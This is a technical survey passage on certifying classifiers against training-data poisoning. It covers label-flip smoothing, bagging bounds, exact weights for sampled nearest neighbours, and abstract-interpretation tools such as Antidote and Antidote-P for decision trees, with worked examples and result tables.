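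$$r\le\frac{-\log\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)}{2(1-2q)\log\bigl((1-q)/q\bigr)}.$$

They apply the method to linear least-squares classifiers, for which they bound p without sampling, and report that the extra computation grows only linearly with the number of training points. On Dogfish, which involves telling dogs from fish in ImageNet photographs, the classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an attack that could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to less than 1%. Smoothing lowered ordinary accuracy on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, where the smoothed classifier was right 94.5% of the time and the undefended one 99.1%.

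For kNN with two labels and an odd k, this kind of smoothing has no effect on any prediction, which a short derivation proves. Let q be above zero and below one half, and let P(s) be the probability that white wins the noisy vote when s of the k neighbours have white labels. Suppose one neighbour's label changes from black to white. This matters only if the other k − 1 noisy votes split evenly, and in that case the neighbour's own noisy vote is white with probability 1 − q instead of q. Therefore

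$$P(s+1)-P(s)=(1-2q)\,\Pr(\text{the other } k-1 \text{ votes split evenly})>0.$$

P(s) therefore rises with every additional white label. Swapping the two colours shows that P(s) + P(k − s) = 1. If white has the majority, s is larger than k − s, so P(s) is larger than P(k − s) and exceeds one half. The smoothed classifier therefore predicts the same label as plain kNN on every training set. Because the two classifiers always agree, they have the same true radius, which vote counting gives as half of the vote margin minus one.

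The general bound can't recover this radius from p alone. In the 4–1 vote on the thirteen-point set, where white wins the noisy vote with probability 0.84992 at q = 0.2, the bound is 0.40, so it doesn't cover even one flip. After one flip, however, the vote is 3–2 and white still wins with probability 0.65408. In an 80–21 vote with the same noise, the bound covers only 5 flips, although the true radius is 29.

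The 4–1 case goes uncertified because the argument treats kNN as a black box. The Neyman–Pearson argument gives the strongest conclusion possible from p alone, but it guarantees only that white's probability stays above 0.39968 after one flip. A better inequality wouldn't help, because some other learner with the same p would change its prediction.

The derivation requires every neighbour to have the same weight. Suppose one white row has weight 9 and ten black rows have weight 1 each. Black wins by 10 to 9 without noise, but with q = 0.2, white wins about 71% of the noisy votes because at least one black row usually flips. In least-squares classifiers the labels have unequal weights, so smoothing can change their predictions.

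Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe their method as the first certified defence against clean-label attacks. They argue that changing an image until it no longer matches its label is theoretically equivalent to changing the label. But their certificate assumes the features are unchanged, so it doesn't cover a row whose features the attacker has changed. For kNN, the vote-margin theorem covers changes to labels and changes to features at the same budget.

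### Bagging and the cost of ignorance

Random sampling of the training set, as in bagging, is another form of noise. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) derive a certificate for bagging when each model learns from m rows drawn with replacement from the n training rows.

If an attacker alters r rows, a sample contains none of them with probability $(1-r/n)^m$, in which case it produces the same model as before. The total-variation argument from the previous section therefore applies with $\tau=1-(1-r/n)^m$, and the prediction is safe if the winner's lead exceeds 2τ.

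Knowing what the attacker can do raises the certified radius. With 60,000 rows, samples of 100 and a lead of 0.9, the closed-form certificates cover 357 altered rows, 386 inserted rows or 1,365 deleted rows. Deletion is the weakest attack because it can make some samples impossible but can't add poisoned ones.

For most learners, there are too many possible samples to compute the label probabilities exactly. Jia and colleagues estimated them by training 1,000 models on 100 MNIST images each, and certified that 91.1% of test images would be classified correctly even if 100 training images were altered, inserted or deleted. The same models are used for every test input, so the training computation per prediction falls as the number of predictions grows.

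Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, extend the argument to sampling without replacement, where the prediction is safe against e altered rows if the winner's lead exceeds

$$2\left(1-\frac{\binom{n-e}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}\right).$$

They also say that their certificate for sampling with replacement is tighter than the earlier one because it omits two rounding terms. Each term is smaller than $1/n^m$, which is less than 10⁻⁴⁷⁷ for n = 60,000 rows and samples of m = 100, so the improvement has no practical effect.

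In a finite ensemble, chance also puts some rows into more samples than others, which these formulas don't account for. In their 2022 paper on joint certification, Chen and colleagues therefore replace the random draws with a deterministic, hash-based selection that limits how many models any one row can affect.

### A closed form for sampled neighbours

If the learner is 1-NN, the defender can compute the average over all samples without drawing any. Rank the n rows by distance from the input, with a fixed rule for ties, and draw m of them without replacement. The row ranked i decides the prediction if the sample contains it and no nearer row, so the other m − 1 rows must come from the n − i farther ones. The probability of this is

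$$w_i=\frac{\binom{n-i}{m-1}}{\binom nm}.$$

Ten rows give 120 possible samples of three. The nearest row determines the prediction in 36 of them, the second nearest in 28, and the following six in 21, 15, 10, 6, 3 and 1. The two farthest rows never determine it, because every sample that contains one of them also contains a nearer row.

The smoothed classifier is therefore a weighted vote, in which the weight of a label is the sum of $w_i$ over its rows. Computing it takes about n additions once the rows are in order, and the weights themselves are the same for every test input. If the defender samples with replacement, the weight is

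$$\left(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^m-\left(1-\frac in\right)^m,$$

which is the probability that every draw has rank i or higher, minus the probability that every draw has a rank above i. For the nearest of ten rows and three draws, this is 0.271, compared with 0.3 without replacement.

Bagged 1-NN is a weighted vote. In *Optimal weighted nearest neighbour classifiers*, Samworth (2011) attributes this result to Hall and Samworth (2005) and to Biau, Cérou and Guyader (2010), and notes that the weights fall approximately exponentially with rank. *On deviation probabilities in non-parametric regression with heavy-tailed noise* (2023) gives the weights for sampling with and without replacement, and *Infinite random forests for imbalanced classification tasks* (2024) studies sampling without replacement. These papers study accuracy and statistical error, not poisoning.

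Samworth's results also show that, for large training sets, this classifier's weights are close to the best possible when the data have many features, and slightly worse than those of ordinary kNN when there is only one. For the error rate to approach the lowest achievable, the sample size m must grow with the training set, but more slowly. A defender can therefore choose a small sampling fraction for robustness without necessarily giving up accuracy.

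The calculation extends to larger k. A sample's k-th nearest row has rank i in

$$\binom{i-1}{k-1}\binom{n-i}{m-k}$$

of the $\binom nm$ samples, and its k − 1 nearer neighbours are then equally likely to be any k − 1 of the i − 1 rows ahead of it. With two labels, let $a_i$ of those rows be white and $b_i$ black, let $y_i$ be 1 if row i is white and 0 otherwise, and let k be odd. White wins with probability

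$$\frac{1}{\binom nm}\sum_i\binom{n-i}{m-k}\sum_{j+y_i>k/2}\binom{a_i}{j}\binom{b_i}{k-1-j}.$$

This takes about nk steps. In the thirteen-point set, the labels in order of distance from an input at 5, with ties going to the smaller number, are one black, six white, one black, one white and four black. Plain 1-NN predicts black, but sampled 1-NN with samples of three predicts white with probability 206/286, or 0.72. With samples of five and k = 3, the probability of predicting white is 1,152/1,287, or 0.90.

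### The exact worst case for sampled 1-NN

The certificate for bagging must hold for every learner. For sampled 1-NN with two labels, the weights also give the true radius. The derivation uses only the order of the rows.

The most damaging way to alter e rows is to relabel the e nearest rows with the winning label. Replacing those rows with new ones next to the input does no more damage, because each remaining row with the winning label loses e rows in front of it and gains e others, so its rank and weight stay the same. Replacing farther rows instead, or rows that already have the rival label, leaves at least as many rows with the winning label among the nearest j for every j. Since the weights fall with rank, this can't reduce the winning label's total any further. The prediction is therefore safe exactly when the winning label still has more than half of the weight after its e nearest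 rows are relabelled.

In the thirteen-point set with samples of three, white has 206 of the 286 units of weight. Relabelling its nearest row removes 55, leaving 151, which is still more than the required 143. Relabelling the next one removes another 45 and changes the prediction, so the true radius is one. The general bound cannot certify this radius because it requires a lead of 132 units for one altered row, and white leads by only 126.

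The next table shows when the two agree in a larger example, with 1,000 rows, samples of ten and white as the predicted label. It includes plain kNN with k = 133 because that value gives the same radius as sampled 1-NN when every row is white.

| Black rows | Plain kNN, true radius | Sampled 1-NN, true radius | Sampled 1-NN, general bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| The 20 nearest | 46 | 46 | 37 |
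| Those ranked 114 to 133 | 46 | 55 | 55 |

The general bound counts a sample as lost if it contains any altered row. For 1-NN, this is correct when the altered rows are the nearest and had all voted for the winner, as in the first and last rows of the table. So 1-NN is one of the learners for which the general certificate can't be improved. In the table's middle row, some of the samples with altered rows were already voting black, but the bound counts them as new losses.

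The last row shows the benefit of sampling over plain kNN. Twenty black rows at the edge of the neighbourhood reduce plain kNN's radius by 20, because it gives the 133rd neighbour the same vote as the first. They reduce sampled 1-NN's radius by 11, because it gives them only about 6% of the weight.

When k is greater than 1, a row's influence depends on the other rows' labels, because its vote matters only when the other votes are nearly tied. Relabelling the nearest rows is therefore no longer guaranteed to be the worst attack. The general bound still applies, and the closed form gives the exact lead to use in it.

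### Small changes to many rows

The number of steps certification takes depends on what each kind of noise can change. The step counts in the table exclude the search for neighbours and assume two labels.

| Noise | Approximate steps per input | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | k | Any change to a few rows |
| Label flips | k | The same as without noise |
| Sampling, 1-NN | n | Any change to a few rows |
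| Sampling, k above 1 | nk | Any change to a few rows |
| Gaussian, on features | nLK | Small changes to many rows |

The extra computation that dynamic programming requires thus gives protection against a different attack. With K = 3, vote counting covers at most one altered row, however large the change. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, smoothing covers 41 rows if each changes by 0.1, four if each changes by 0.3, and none if each changes by 0.7.

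But K = 3 puts vote counting at a disadvantage, because its certified radius grows with k and a larger k takes little extra computation. A unanimous vote among 83 neighbours also covers 41 altered rows, with no limit on how much each row changes. The Gaussian certificate is more useful only when the attacker can alter more rows than about half the largest k that still gives good accuracy.

If the attacker can change every row, the same vote covers a change of only about 0.003 per image, as calculated earlier for CIFAR-10. That is smaller than the 0.0039 change made by shifting one pixel by one of the usual 255 brightness steps, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

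If the attacker has a separate limit on each row, the noise-free test from the previous section works better. With two labels, it takes only about n steps and gives the true radius of plain kNN. With more than two labels, the defender can again count all the rivals as one label, which makes the certificate sound but not complete.

The remaining reason to use Gaussian smoothing, despite the extra computation, is that the smoothed classifier may be more robust to wrong labels, as the Spambase results suggest. But sampled 1-NN also spreads the vote over more rows with much less computation, and its certificate covers wrong labels, which RAB's does not. Comparing the two on the same data would show whether Gaussian smoothing is more accurate.

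### The price of exact answers for other learners

Exact answers take little computation for nearest neighbours because the effect of a changed row on the vote is easy to calculate. In a model trained by gradient descent, a changed row alters the parameters at one step and so affects every later step. The mixed-integer program of Sosnin and colleagues represents this whole process, with a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker changes each training row and further variables for the parameters, gradients and test predictions.

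Each attack the solver finds gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and relaxed versions of the problem give an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, the result is exact. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

Sosnin and colleagues allowed one hour and eight processor threads per problem, and every model was a single linear layer. On Halfmoons, an artificial dataset with 100 training points in two interlocking crescents, the solver proved an exact answer only for up to five flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100. A helper program searches for good attacks by retraining the model on many candidate label sets in parallel, but it can try every possible set only for up to about four flips.

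Regression was easier because the squared error needs no binary variables of its own. On a dataset of 320 diabetes patients, the solver found the optimal attack for an attacker who could change 50 labels by up to 0.5 each. The objective was to keep the training error high, and the attack made the error oscillate instead of settling.

Comparing an hour of computation for the mixed-integer program with a single subtraction for kNN overstates the difference, because the two methods solve different problems. On Halfmoons, the program finds the largest number of errors that one attack can cause across 40 test points. Vote counting covers one prediction at a time, and the corresponding joint problem for kNN is probably hard too. The program also handles learners for which no simple formula exists.

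Some certificates for gradient training need less computation. They track a range for every parameter through training, but on these problems the ranges became so wide that the certified test accuracy was 0% in every setting. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to their smaller datasets, since each row has less influence in the larger datasets used in earlier work. Abstract training of decision trees also tracks a range of possible results, but the computation it needs depends mainly on how many different splits the attacker could cause.

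## Training a decision tree on every possible poisoned set at once

Inserting a training row labelled white can turn a decision tree's prediction from white to black, which can never happen in a nearest-neighbour vote with two labels and a fixed k. The twelve rows below have three yes-or-no features, A, B and C.

| A | B | C | Colour | Number of rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | white | 5 |
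| yes | no | yes | white | 1 |
| yes | no | no | black | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | black | 1 |
| no | no | yes | black | 3 |

Suppose the attacker inserted the single white row on the second line. Without it, the weighted Gini impurity is 2.9 for a split on A, 1.7 for B and 4.4 for C. The learner chooses the lowest, so it splits on B. All the rows without B are black, and a second split, on A, separates the remaining rows by colour.

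The inserted white row falls in the part that was all black, which raises B's score to 3.3, while A's score rises only to 3.0. The learner now splits on A, then on C, and doesn't use B. Both trees classify all their training rows correctly, but for an input that has A and B and lacks C, the clean tree predicts white and the poisoned tree predicts black. The inserted row isn't close to this input, since they differ in two of the three features. The seven nearest rows are five white and two black, so kNN with k = 7 would predict white with or without the insertion.

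Hara and Yoshida (2023), in *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning*, trace this kind of instability to near-ties between splits. If one split classifies 90 training rows correctly and another 89, the greedy learner takes the first. Removing a few rows can reverse the order, say to 85 and 86, and the learner then builds a different tree. They trained a tree on 436 rows of a breast-cancer dataset, then retrained it 100 times, each time leaving out a random tenth of the rows. Only 10 of the new trees had the same structure as the original.

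Different trees can make the same predictions. *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning* (Dwyer and Holte, 2007) distinguishes structural stability, where the trees look alike, from semantic stability, where they make similar predictions. In one example, two trees use the same two splits in opposite orders and give the same label to every test point. A certificate against poisoning requires only semantic stability, and only for one input.

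A certificate also has to cover the worst case. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, remove one training row at a time and measure how often a test point's prediction changes. A low average is reassuring when rows go missing by chance, but an attacker can choose a row whose removal changes the prediction. A certificate for a single removed row has to prove that no such row exists.

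### Following one input down the tree

Antidote, a tool by Drews and colleagues, proves such statements for larger budgets by abstract interpretation. It uses the removal model from the first section, so it has to show that removing any n or fewer of the observed rows doesn't change the label.

Drews and colleagues first simplify the learner. Ordinary training builds both sides of every split, but a given test input reaches only one. Their version picks the best split, keeps only the rows on the test input's side, and repeats this on those rows. It stops when ordinary training would, and predicts the majority class of the remaining rows.

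Learning only the path that one input takes gives the same label as learning the full tree, because the choice of a split depends only on the rows that reach it. It also makes the proof much simpler, because Antidote only has to describe the sets of rows that could remain at each step along the path, rather than a set of possible trees. In a tree of depth 4, that path has at most four splits, while the full tree can have 15.

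### One pair for all the candidate sets

Antidote describes a huge collection of training sets with a pair (T, n), which stands for every set obtained by removing at most n rows from the set T. At the start, T is the whole observed set and n is the attacker's budget, so the description is exact.

If the learner splits on a question φ and the input satisfies it, the new pair is

$$\bigl(T_\varphi,\ \min(n,|T_\varphi|)\bigr),$$

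where $T_\varphi$ contains the rows of T that satisfy φ. The number of removable rows stays the same unless fewer than n rows remain, because all the attacker's rows could be on this side of the split.

In the thirteen-point set with a budget of two, splitting on x ≤ 10 sends the input at 5 to a part with seven white and two black rows. Up to two of these nine rows may be missing, which gives 46 possible sets. Antidote represents all 46 by storing the nine rows and the number two.

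Next come the class shares. Suppose a part has N rows, c of them belong to some class, and fewer than N rows may be missing. The smallest possible share of that class comes from removing n of its own rows, and the largest from removing n others. The share therefore lies in the interval

$$\left[\frac{\max(0,\,c-n)}{N-n},\ \frac{\min(c,\,N-n)}{N-n}\right].$$

For the nine rows above, the white share lies between 5/7 and 1. If all the rows may be missing, Antidote uses the interval from 0 to 1.

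Antidote then calculates impurity and split scores from these intervals. To multiply two intervals of positive numbers, it multiplies their lower ends together and their upper ends together. The resulting range for each split contains its score on every candidate set.

### Choosing a split without knowing the data

The learner picks the split with the lowest score, and that split may differ between candidate sets. Antidote finds the lowest upper end of any split's score range and keeps every split whose lower end doesn't exceed it, including splits that could tie for the lowest score. Li and colleagues use the same rule for values of k.

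The calculation is easier to follow with more than thirteen rows. Suppose each of the thirteen points appears ten times, giving 130 rows, up to three of which may be the attacker's. Splitting on x ≤ 10 puts 70 white and 20 black rows on the left and 40 black rows on the right.

On the left, the white share lies between 67/87 and 70/87, or 0.770 and 0.805, and the black share between 0.195 and 0.230. Each class contributes its share times one minus its share to the impurity. For white, that is at least 0.770 × 0.195 = 0.150 and at most 0.805 × 0.230 = 0.185. Black contributes the same, so the impurity is between 0.301 and 0.370. Multiplying by the number of rows (87 to 90) gives a score between 26.2 and 33.3. The right side is all black, so it adds nothing to the score.

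The closest alternative is x ≤ 9, whose score is at least 36.2, so Antidote keeps only x ≤ 10. If the tree stops after one split, the input at 5 falls in the left part, where the white share is at least 0.77 and the black share at most 0.23.

That settles the label, because Antidote proves a prediction robust when the lower end of one class's share is above the upper end of every other class's share. This calculation covers 366,276 candidate training sets without training a tree on any of them.

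### Early stopping and thresholds between values

The learner stops early if all remaining rows have the same class, so Antidote checks whether that could happen. With seven white rows, two black rows and two removals allowed, training could stop because both black rows may be missing. Antidote then follows two cases. In one, training stops with seven white rows and no removals left. In the other, training continues with the original pair. This is safe but slightly wasteful, because that pair still includes the case that has already stopped.

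A split might also be useless on some candidate sets because all their rows fall on one side. Antidote still considers such a split, but doesn't use its score to rule out others. If no split is certain to separate the rows, Antidote keeps every split that might separate them, along with the possibility that training stops.

For numerical features, decision-tree programs usually put thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the data, so removing a row can create a new threshold. In the thirteen-point set, the neighbouring values 4 and 7 give a threshold of 5.5. If the point at 4 is removed, the neighbours become 3 and 7, and the threshold is 5. If up to n rows can be removed, there can be roughly n + 1 times as many thresholds as rows.

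Antidote covers every threshold the learner could pick by keeping one symbolic threshold for each gap between adjacent observed values, rather than listing the thresholds individually. Each symbolic threshold can lie anywhere in its gap, so an input inside the gap could fall on either side of the split, and Antidote has to follow both sides. The worked example avoids this complication by using fixed thresholds.

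### Where the precision goes

When several splits might be best, the input may reach several different parts of the data. The basic version of Antidote combines them into one pair. For $(T_1,n_1)$ and $(T_2,n_2)$, it takes all the rows that occur in either part, and sets the number of removable rows to

$$\max\bigl(|T_1\setminus T_2|+n_2,\ |T_2\setminus T_1|+n_1\bigr).$$

This allows enough removals to get back to either part and then use that part's own budget, so the new pair covers everything the two old pairs did, and usually much more.

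Drews and colleagues give an example with nine points (0 to 4 and 7 to 10), of which up to one can be removed, and an input at 4. If the best split could be x ≤ 3 or x ≤ 4, the input reaches either the points 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10 or the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each part represents six possible sets, so there are twelve in all. The combined pair has all nine points with up to five removable, which represents 382 sets. A proof has to cover all of these, although most could never occur.

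Interval arithmetic also loses precision because it treats linked quantities as independent. In the 130-row example, the white share reaches 0.805 only if the missing rows are black, one minus the white share reaches 0.230 only if they are white, and the part has 90 rows only if none are missing. The upper bound of 33.3 combines all three values, although no single training set can produce them together. The true maximum is 31.1, the score on the observed data, because removing rows can never raise a split's score.

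The explanation in the paper uses a formula for the class shares that loses even more precision. It treats the number of white rows and the total number of rows as independent, so for seven white and two black rows with two removals, the lower bound on the white share is 5/9 instead of 5/7. The software uses the more precise formula given above.

Antidote also does not track why a split was chosen. A split may be best only if certain rows are missing, which uses up some of the attacker's budget, but Antidote still allows the full budget at the next step. The 2022 verifier for kNN has the same weakness with its choice of k.

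### Keeping the cases separate

Drews and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by keeping the cases separate. The second version of Antidote stores a list of pairs, one for each route the input might take. It proves the prediction robust if every pair leads to the same label.

The next table gives the results for the 130 rows, using one split and an input of 5. The prediction is proved to be white only if the lowest possible white share exceeds one half.

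| Removable rows | Splits that might be best | Lowest white share, cases combined | Lowest white share, cases separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x ≤ 10 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 7 | x ≤ 8, 9, 10 or 11 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 8 | the same four, or x ≤ 3 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

With seven removable rows, both versions prove the prediction, but combining the cases raises the number of removable rows from 7 to 37, and the proof barely succeeds. With eight, Antidote can no longer rule out the split x ≤ 3. That split would send the input to a part with more black rows than white, so both versions fail.

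The prediction is still safe. Removing one row lowers a split's score by less than 2 and never raises it. On the observed data, x ≤ 10 scores 31.1 and x ≤ 3 scores 59.4, so x ≤ 3 cannot win after 14 removals. The other splits that could make the prediction black score even higher. The true radius is therefore at least 14, while Antidote can prove only 7. Keeping the cases separate doesn't help here because interval arithmetic has already failed to rule out x ≤ 3.

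This affects small datasets most, because each removable row is a larger share of the data. On the original thirteen points, which Drews and colleagues use to explain their method, the published formulas can't prove that the prediction for 5 stays the same if even one row may be removed. The score of x ≤ 10 is between 1.5 and 3.9, and the score of x ≤ 3 is at least 3.0, so Antidote has to keep both splits. Yet for a budget of two, the one-split tree predicts white for 5 whichever of the 92 candidate sets it is trained on.

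Keeping the cases separate also takes more time and memory. In a later version of the paper, Drews and colleagues note that the number of pairs may grow exponentially with the depth of the tree. For example, if each step leaves four possible splits, there can be four pairs after one step and 256 after four.

### What Antidote proved

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five datasets. Iris is the set of flower measurements from the kNN experiments. Mammographic Masses and Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer are used to train classifiers to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. The other two contain the handwritten digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, once in greyscale and once with every pixel rounded to black or white. The team ran the proofs on 100 randomly chosen test images from each MNIST version and on the whole test set for the other three datasets.

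The last column gives the average running time with separate cases, a depth of 3, and about 0.5% of the training rows removable.

| Dataset | Training rows | Features | Accuracy, depth 2 | Accuracy, depth 4 | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 120 | 4 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.1 seconds |
| Mammographic Masses | 664 | 5 | 83.1% | 80.7% | 0.2 seconds |
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 456 | 30 | 92.0% | 94.7% | 26 seconds |
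| MNIST 1 and 7, black and white | 13,007 | 784 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 32 seconds |
| MNIST 1 and 7, greyscale | 13,007 | 784 | 97.6% | 98.7% | over an hour |

On greyscale MNIST, every attempt at depth 3 hit the one-hour limit, even when only 0.05% of the rows (six or seven images) could be removed. The black-and-white version has the same number of images and pixels, so the difference must come from the thresholds. A black-or-white pixel allows one split, while a greyscale pixel allows many, and several of them may have almost the same score. Numerical features probably also explain why the Wisconsin dataset took nearly as long as black-and-white MNIST, even though only about two of its rows (0.5%) could be removed.

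At depth 2, Antidote did much better on greyscale images. It proved 38 of the 100 predictions safe against 64 inserted images, about 0.5% of the training set. Each proof took about 800 seconds on average and covered about 10¹⁷⁴ candidate training sets. For one image of a 7, Antidote took 90 seconds to prove the prediction safe against 192 insertions, or about 10⁴³² candidate sets.

Drews and colleagues count a proof whether or not the predicted label is right, so these shares aren't certified accuracy. The difference is probably small, because accuracy at this depth is 97.6%.

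The black-and-white images allow a direct comparison of the two versions at depth 3 with 64 removable rows.

| | Cases combined | Cases separate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions proved, out of 100 | 15 | 52 |
| Average time | 0.7 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Average memory | 150 MB | 1,650 MB |

Keeping the cases separate more than tripled the number of proofs, but took about 46 times as long and 11 times as much memory. With 64 removable rows, its average running time was 0.3 seconds at depth 1, 0.5 seconds at depth 2, 32 seconds at depth 3 and 933 seconds at depth 4.

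The combined version never ran out of time. It finished 95% of its runs within 20 seconds, and the longest took 232 seconds. Some of this speed comes from the test procedure, which started with one removable row and doubled the number for each input until its proof failed. The combined version failed sooner, so it attempted fewer of the hard cases. But it proved one prediction at depth 4 with 128 removable rows, where the separate version always timed out. Drews and colleagues therefore count a prediction as proved if either version succeeds, and suggest combining only some of the cases as a compromise.

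Deeper trees are usually harder to certify, but the Iris dataset is an exception. With one split, the tree leaves two of the three flower species mixed in equal numbers. Removing a single row can change the majority, so Antidote could prove very little. A second split separates the two species, which makes the predictions more stable and raises accuracy from 20% to 90%.

### What an unproved prediction means

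Antidote fails to prove a prediction robust if the final intervals overlap, if it runs out of memory (the test machine had 160 GB), or if it reaches the one-hour time limit. None of these outcomes shows that an attack exists. At depth 2, the 62 greyscale images without a proof at 64 insertions could all be safe or all be vulnerable. The 130-row example shows that intervals can overlap even when the attacker would need nearly twice the stated budget to succeed.

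If the analysis times out, it might still produce a proof with more computing time or with the combined version. When the intervals overlap, more time won't help, but keeping the cases separate may if the user has only tried the combined version.

Unlike the 2023 method for kNN, Antidote doesn't search for counterexamples. A user could add such a search by removing suspicious rows and retraining. This is quick for small trees, but there are too many possible sets (10¹⁷⁴) to try them all.

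### Later work on trees and forests

The main successor, *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021), is by two of the same researchers and a new co-author. It reworks the method to cover wrong labels and missing rows as well as inserted ones. No tool from 2025 or 2026 seems to improve on these results for ordinary greedy trees. Recent work on certificates for particular learners mostly covers other kinds of model. The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues is for models trained by gradient descent, and *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) approximates how many labels an attacker must change to alter a linear classifier's prediction.

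Nobody seems to have extended abstract training to random forests, which combine many trees trained on random samples of the data. The evidence on their robustness to poisoning is experimental. In one test from *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022), the heaviest poisoning reduced a single forest's accuracy from 94.9% to 77.5%, but reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of 15 forests only from 90.6% to 90.2%. These figures cover only the attacks the researchers tried, and a better attack might do more damage.

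Another option is to change how the tree learns. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) addresses instability in health care, where retraining on new patient records can change a tree noticeably. Hara and Yoshida replace the greedy choice of split with a random one that favours high-scoring splits, so that splits with nearly equal scores have nearly equal chances of being chosen, both before and after a few rows are removed. With the random choices fixed in advance, 72 of the 100 retrained breast-cancer trees had the same structure as the original, compared with 10 for the greedy learner.

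Hara and Yoshida's method lowers training accuracy somewhat, and its guarantee is an average over randomly removed rows, so it isn't a certificate against an attacker. But near-ties between splits also make Antidote keep so many of them, so a learner that avoided near-ties might be easier to certify. Hara and Yoshida's method would still need a new analysis, because it chooses splits at random and could choose any of them.

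## Decision trees under flipped labels, missing rows and invented rows

Antidote only covers rows that an attacker inserted, not wrong labels or removed rows. Meyer and colleagues extend it to all three and let the user restrict the possible changes to one group of rows. Their main concern is bias, such as loan decisions that wrongly rejected some applicants, but the proof is the same whether or not the errors were deliberate.

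### Stating what may be wrong with the data

The user writes a "bias model", which lists the kinds of change that are possible, how many of each, and which rows they may affect. For an observed training set T, the three basic kinds are

$$\text{MISS}_m(T)=\{T'\supseteq T:\ |T'\setminus T|\le m\},$$

$$\text{FLIP}_l(T)=\{T':\ T' \text{ has the same features as } T \text{ and at most } l \text{ different labels}\},$$

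$$\text{FAKE}_k(T)=\{T'\subseteq T:\ |T\setminus T'|\le k\}.$$

Each error model is a set of possible clean datasets. FAKE is Antidote's removal model, in which up to k observed rows are invented. MISS adds up to m rows that the data should have contained. If a feature can take any real value, MISS includes infinitely many datasets, so checking them one at a time is impossible.

The user can limit each kind of change to rows that meet a condition, for example by allowing label flips only for women, or only for women labelled as rejected. When the user combines several kinds of change, Antidote-P, the extended tool, handles additions first, flips second and removals last, because this order can produce every dataset that any other order could. For example, if the missing rows are all women with label 1 and any woman's label may be wrong, adding a row and then flipping its label gives a new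 row with label 0. If the flips came first, every new row would have label 1.

Overwriting a row removes the original and adds an invented one, so the combination of MISS and FAKE also covers this attack.

### One part of a tree under each kind of change

Antidote-P follows the same steps as Antidote and differs mainly in how it bounds the class shares. If a part of the data has N rows, c of them in some class, then that class's share lies in

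$$\left[\frac{c}{N+m},\ \frac{c+m}{N+m}\right]$$

with up to m missing rows, and in

$$\left[\frac{c-\min(l,c)}{N},\ \frac{c+\min(l,N-c)}{N}\right]$$

with up to l flipped labels. Flips leave the number of rows at N, missing rows can raise it to N + m, and removing k invented rows can lower it to N − k.

In the thirteen-point set, the split x ≤ 10 puts seven white and two black points on the left. The table shows how each kind of change affects the left side. The last column gives the range of the left side's contribution to the split's score. This contribution is 3.1 on the observed data.

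| Possible change | White share, one change | White share, three changes | Score, one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 0.67–0.89 | 0.44–1.00 | 1.3–5.3 |
| Missing rows | 0.70–0.80 | 0.58–0.83 | 2.5–4.8 |
| Invented rows | 0.75–0.88 | 0.67–1.00 | 1.5–3.9 |

A flip takes two votes off the margin, while a missing or invented row takes off one. Three flips can therefore turn the 7–2 majority into 4–5, so the prediction might change. With three missing black rows, the vote is 7–5 and white still wins. Flips also give the widest range of scores, which makes it harder to rule out other splits.

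The right side of the split has four black points and no white ones. Removing rows can't make it mixed, so its score stays at zero under FAKE, Antidote's original model. One flipped label (FLIP) can raise the score to 1.5, and one missing white row (MISS) can raise it to 1.6. A split that separates the classes perfectly can therefore get worse under FLIP and MISS, but not under FAKE.

Antidote-P allows the full number of changes on both sides of a split when it calculates the split's score. A single flip can therefore count twice, which makes the range of scores wider than real datasets could produce. The published proof also assumes a fixed list of possible splits, but a missing row could create a new threshold in a learner that puts thresholds halfway between neighbouring values.

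With one change of each kind, the lowest possible white share on the left is 5/9. This happens if a black row is missing, one white label is wrong and another white row is invented.

### Why a limit to one group helps

Meyer and colleagues use an example of nine job applicants to show the effect of limiting label errors to one group. The tree splits the applicants by whether their test score is above 3, and four of the five who scored above 3 were accepted. If any one label might be wrong, the share accepted among these five lies between 0.6 and 1. If only a Black applicant's rejection might be wrong, correcting it can only raise the share, so the range is 0.8 to 1.

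Limiting flips to one group can also help because few members of that group may reach a given part of the tree. If the user allows ten flips but only two members reach that part, at most two labels there can change.

Missing rows are different, because we can't tell from the observed data how many are missing from each part. If the user says only that the missing rows are women, the part could still be missing up to m women with either label, so the published range stays the same. It narrows only if the user also specifies their label.

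### Certification rates on three datasets

Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P on Adult Income (32,561 training rows), Drug Consumption (1,262) and COMPAS (4,629), a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. For each dataset, they used the shallowest tree to which another level would add at most one percentage point of accuracy. The Adult Income tree had two levels of splits and was 83% accurate. The trees for COMPAS and Drug Consumption had one level and were 64% and 76% accurate.

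The next table gives the share of test predictions with a certificate, whether or not the predicted label is correct. The group limits cover women with the negative label in Adult Income and Black people with the positive label in COMPAS.

| Dataset | Possible change | 0.1% of rows | 0.4% of rows | 1% of rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Missing rows | 86.9% | 60.9% | out of memory |
| Adult Income | Flipped labels | 72.9% | 34.8% | out of memory |
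| Adult Income | Flipped labels, one group | 97.0% | 71.0% | 25.8% |
| COMPAS | Missing rows | 81.9% | 45.3% | 9.2% |
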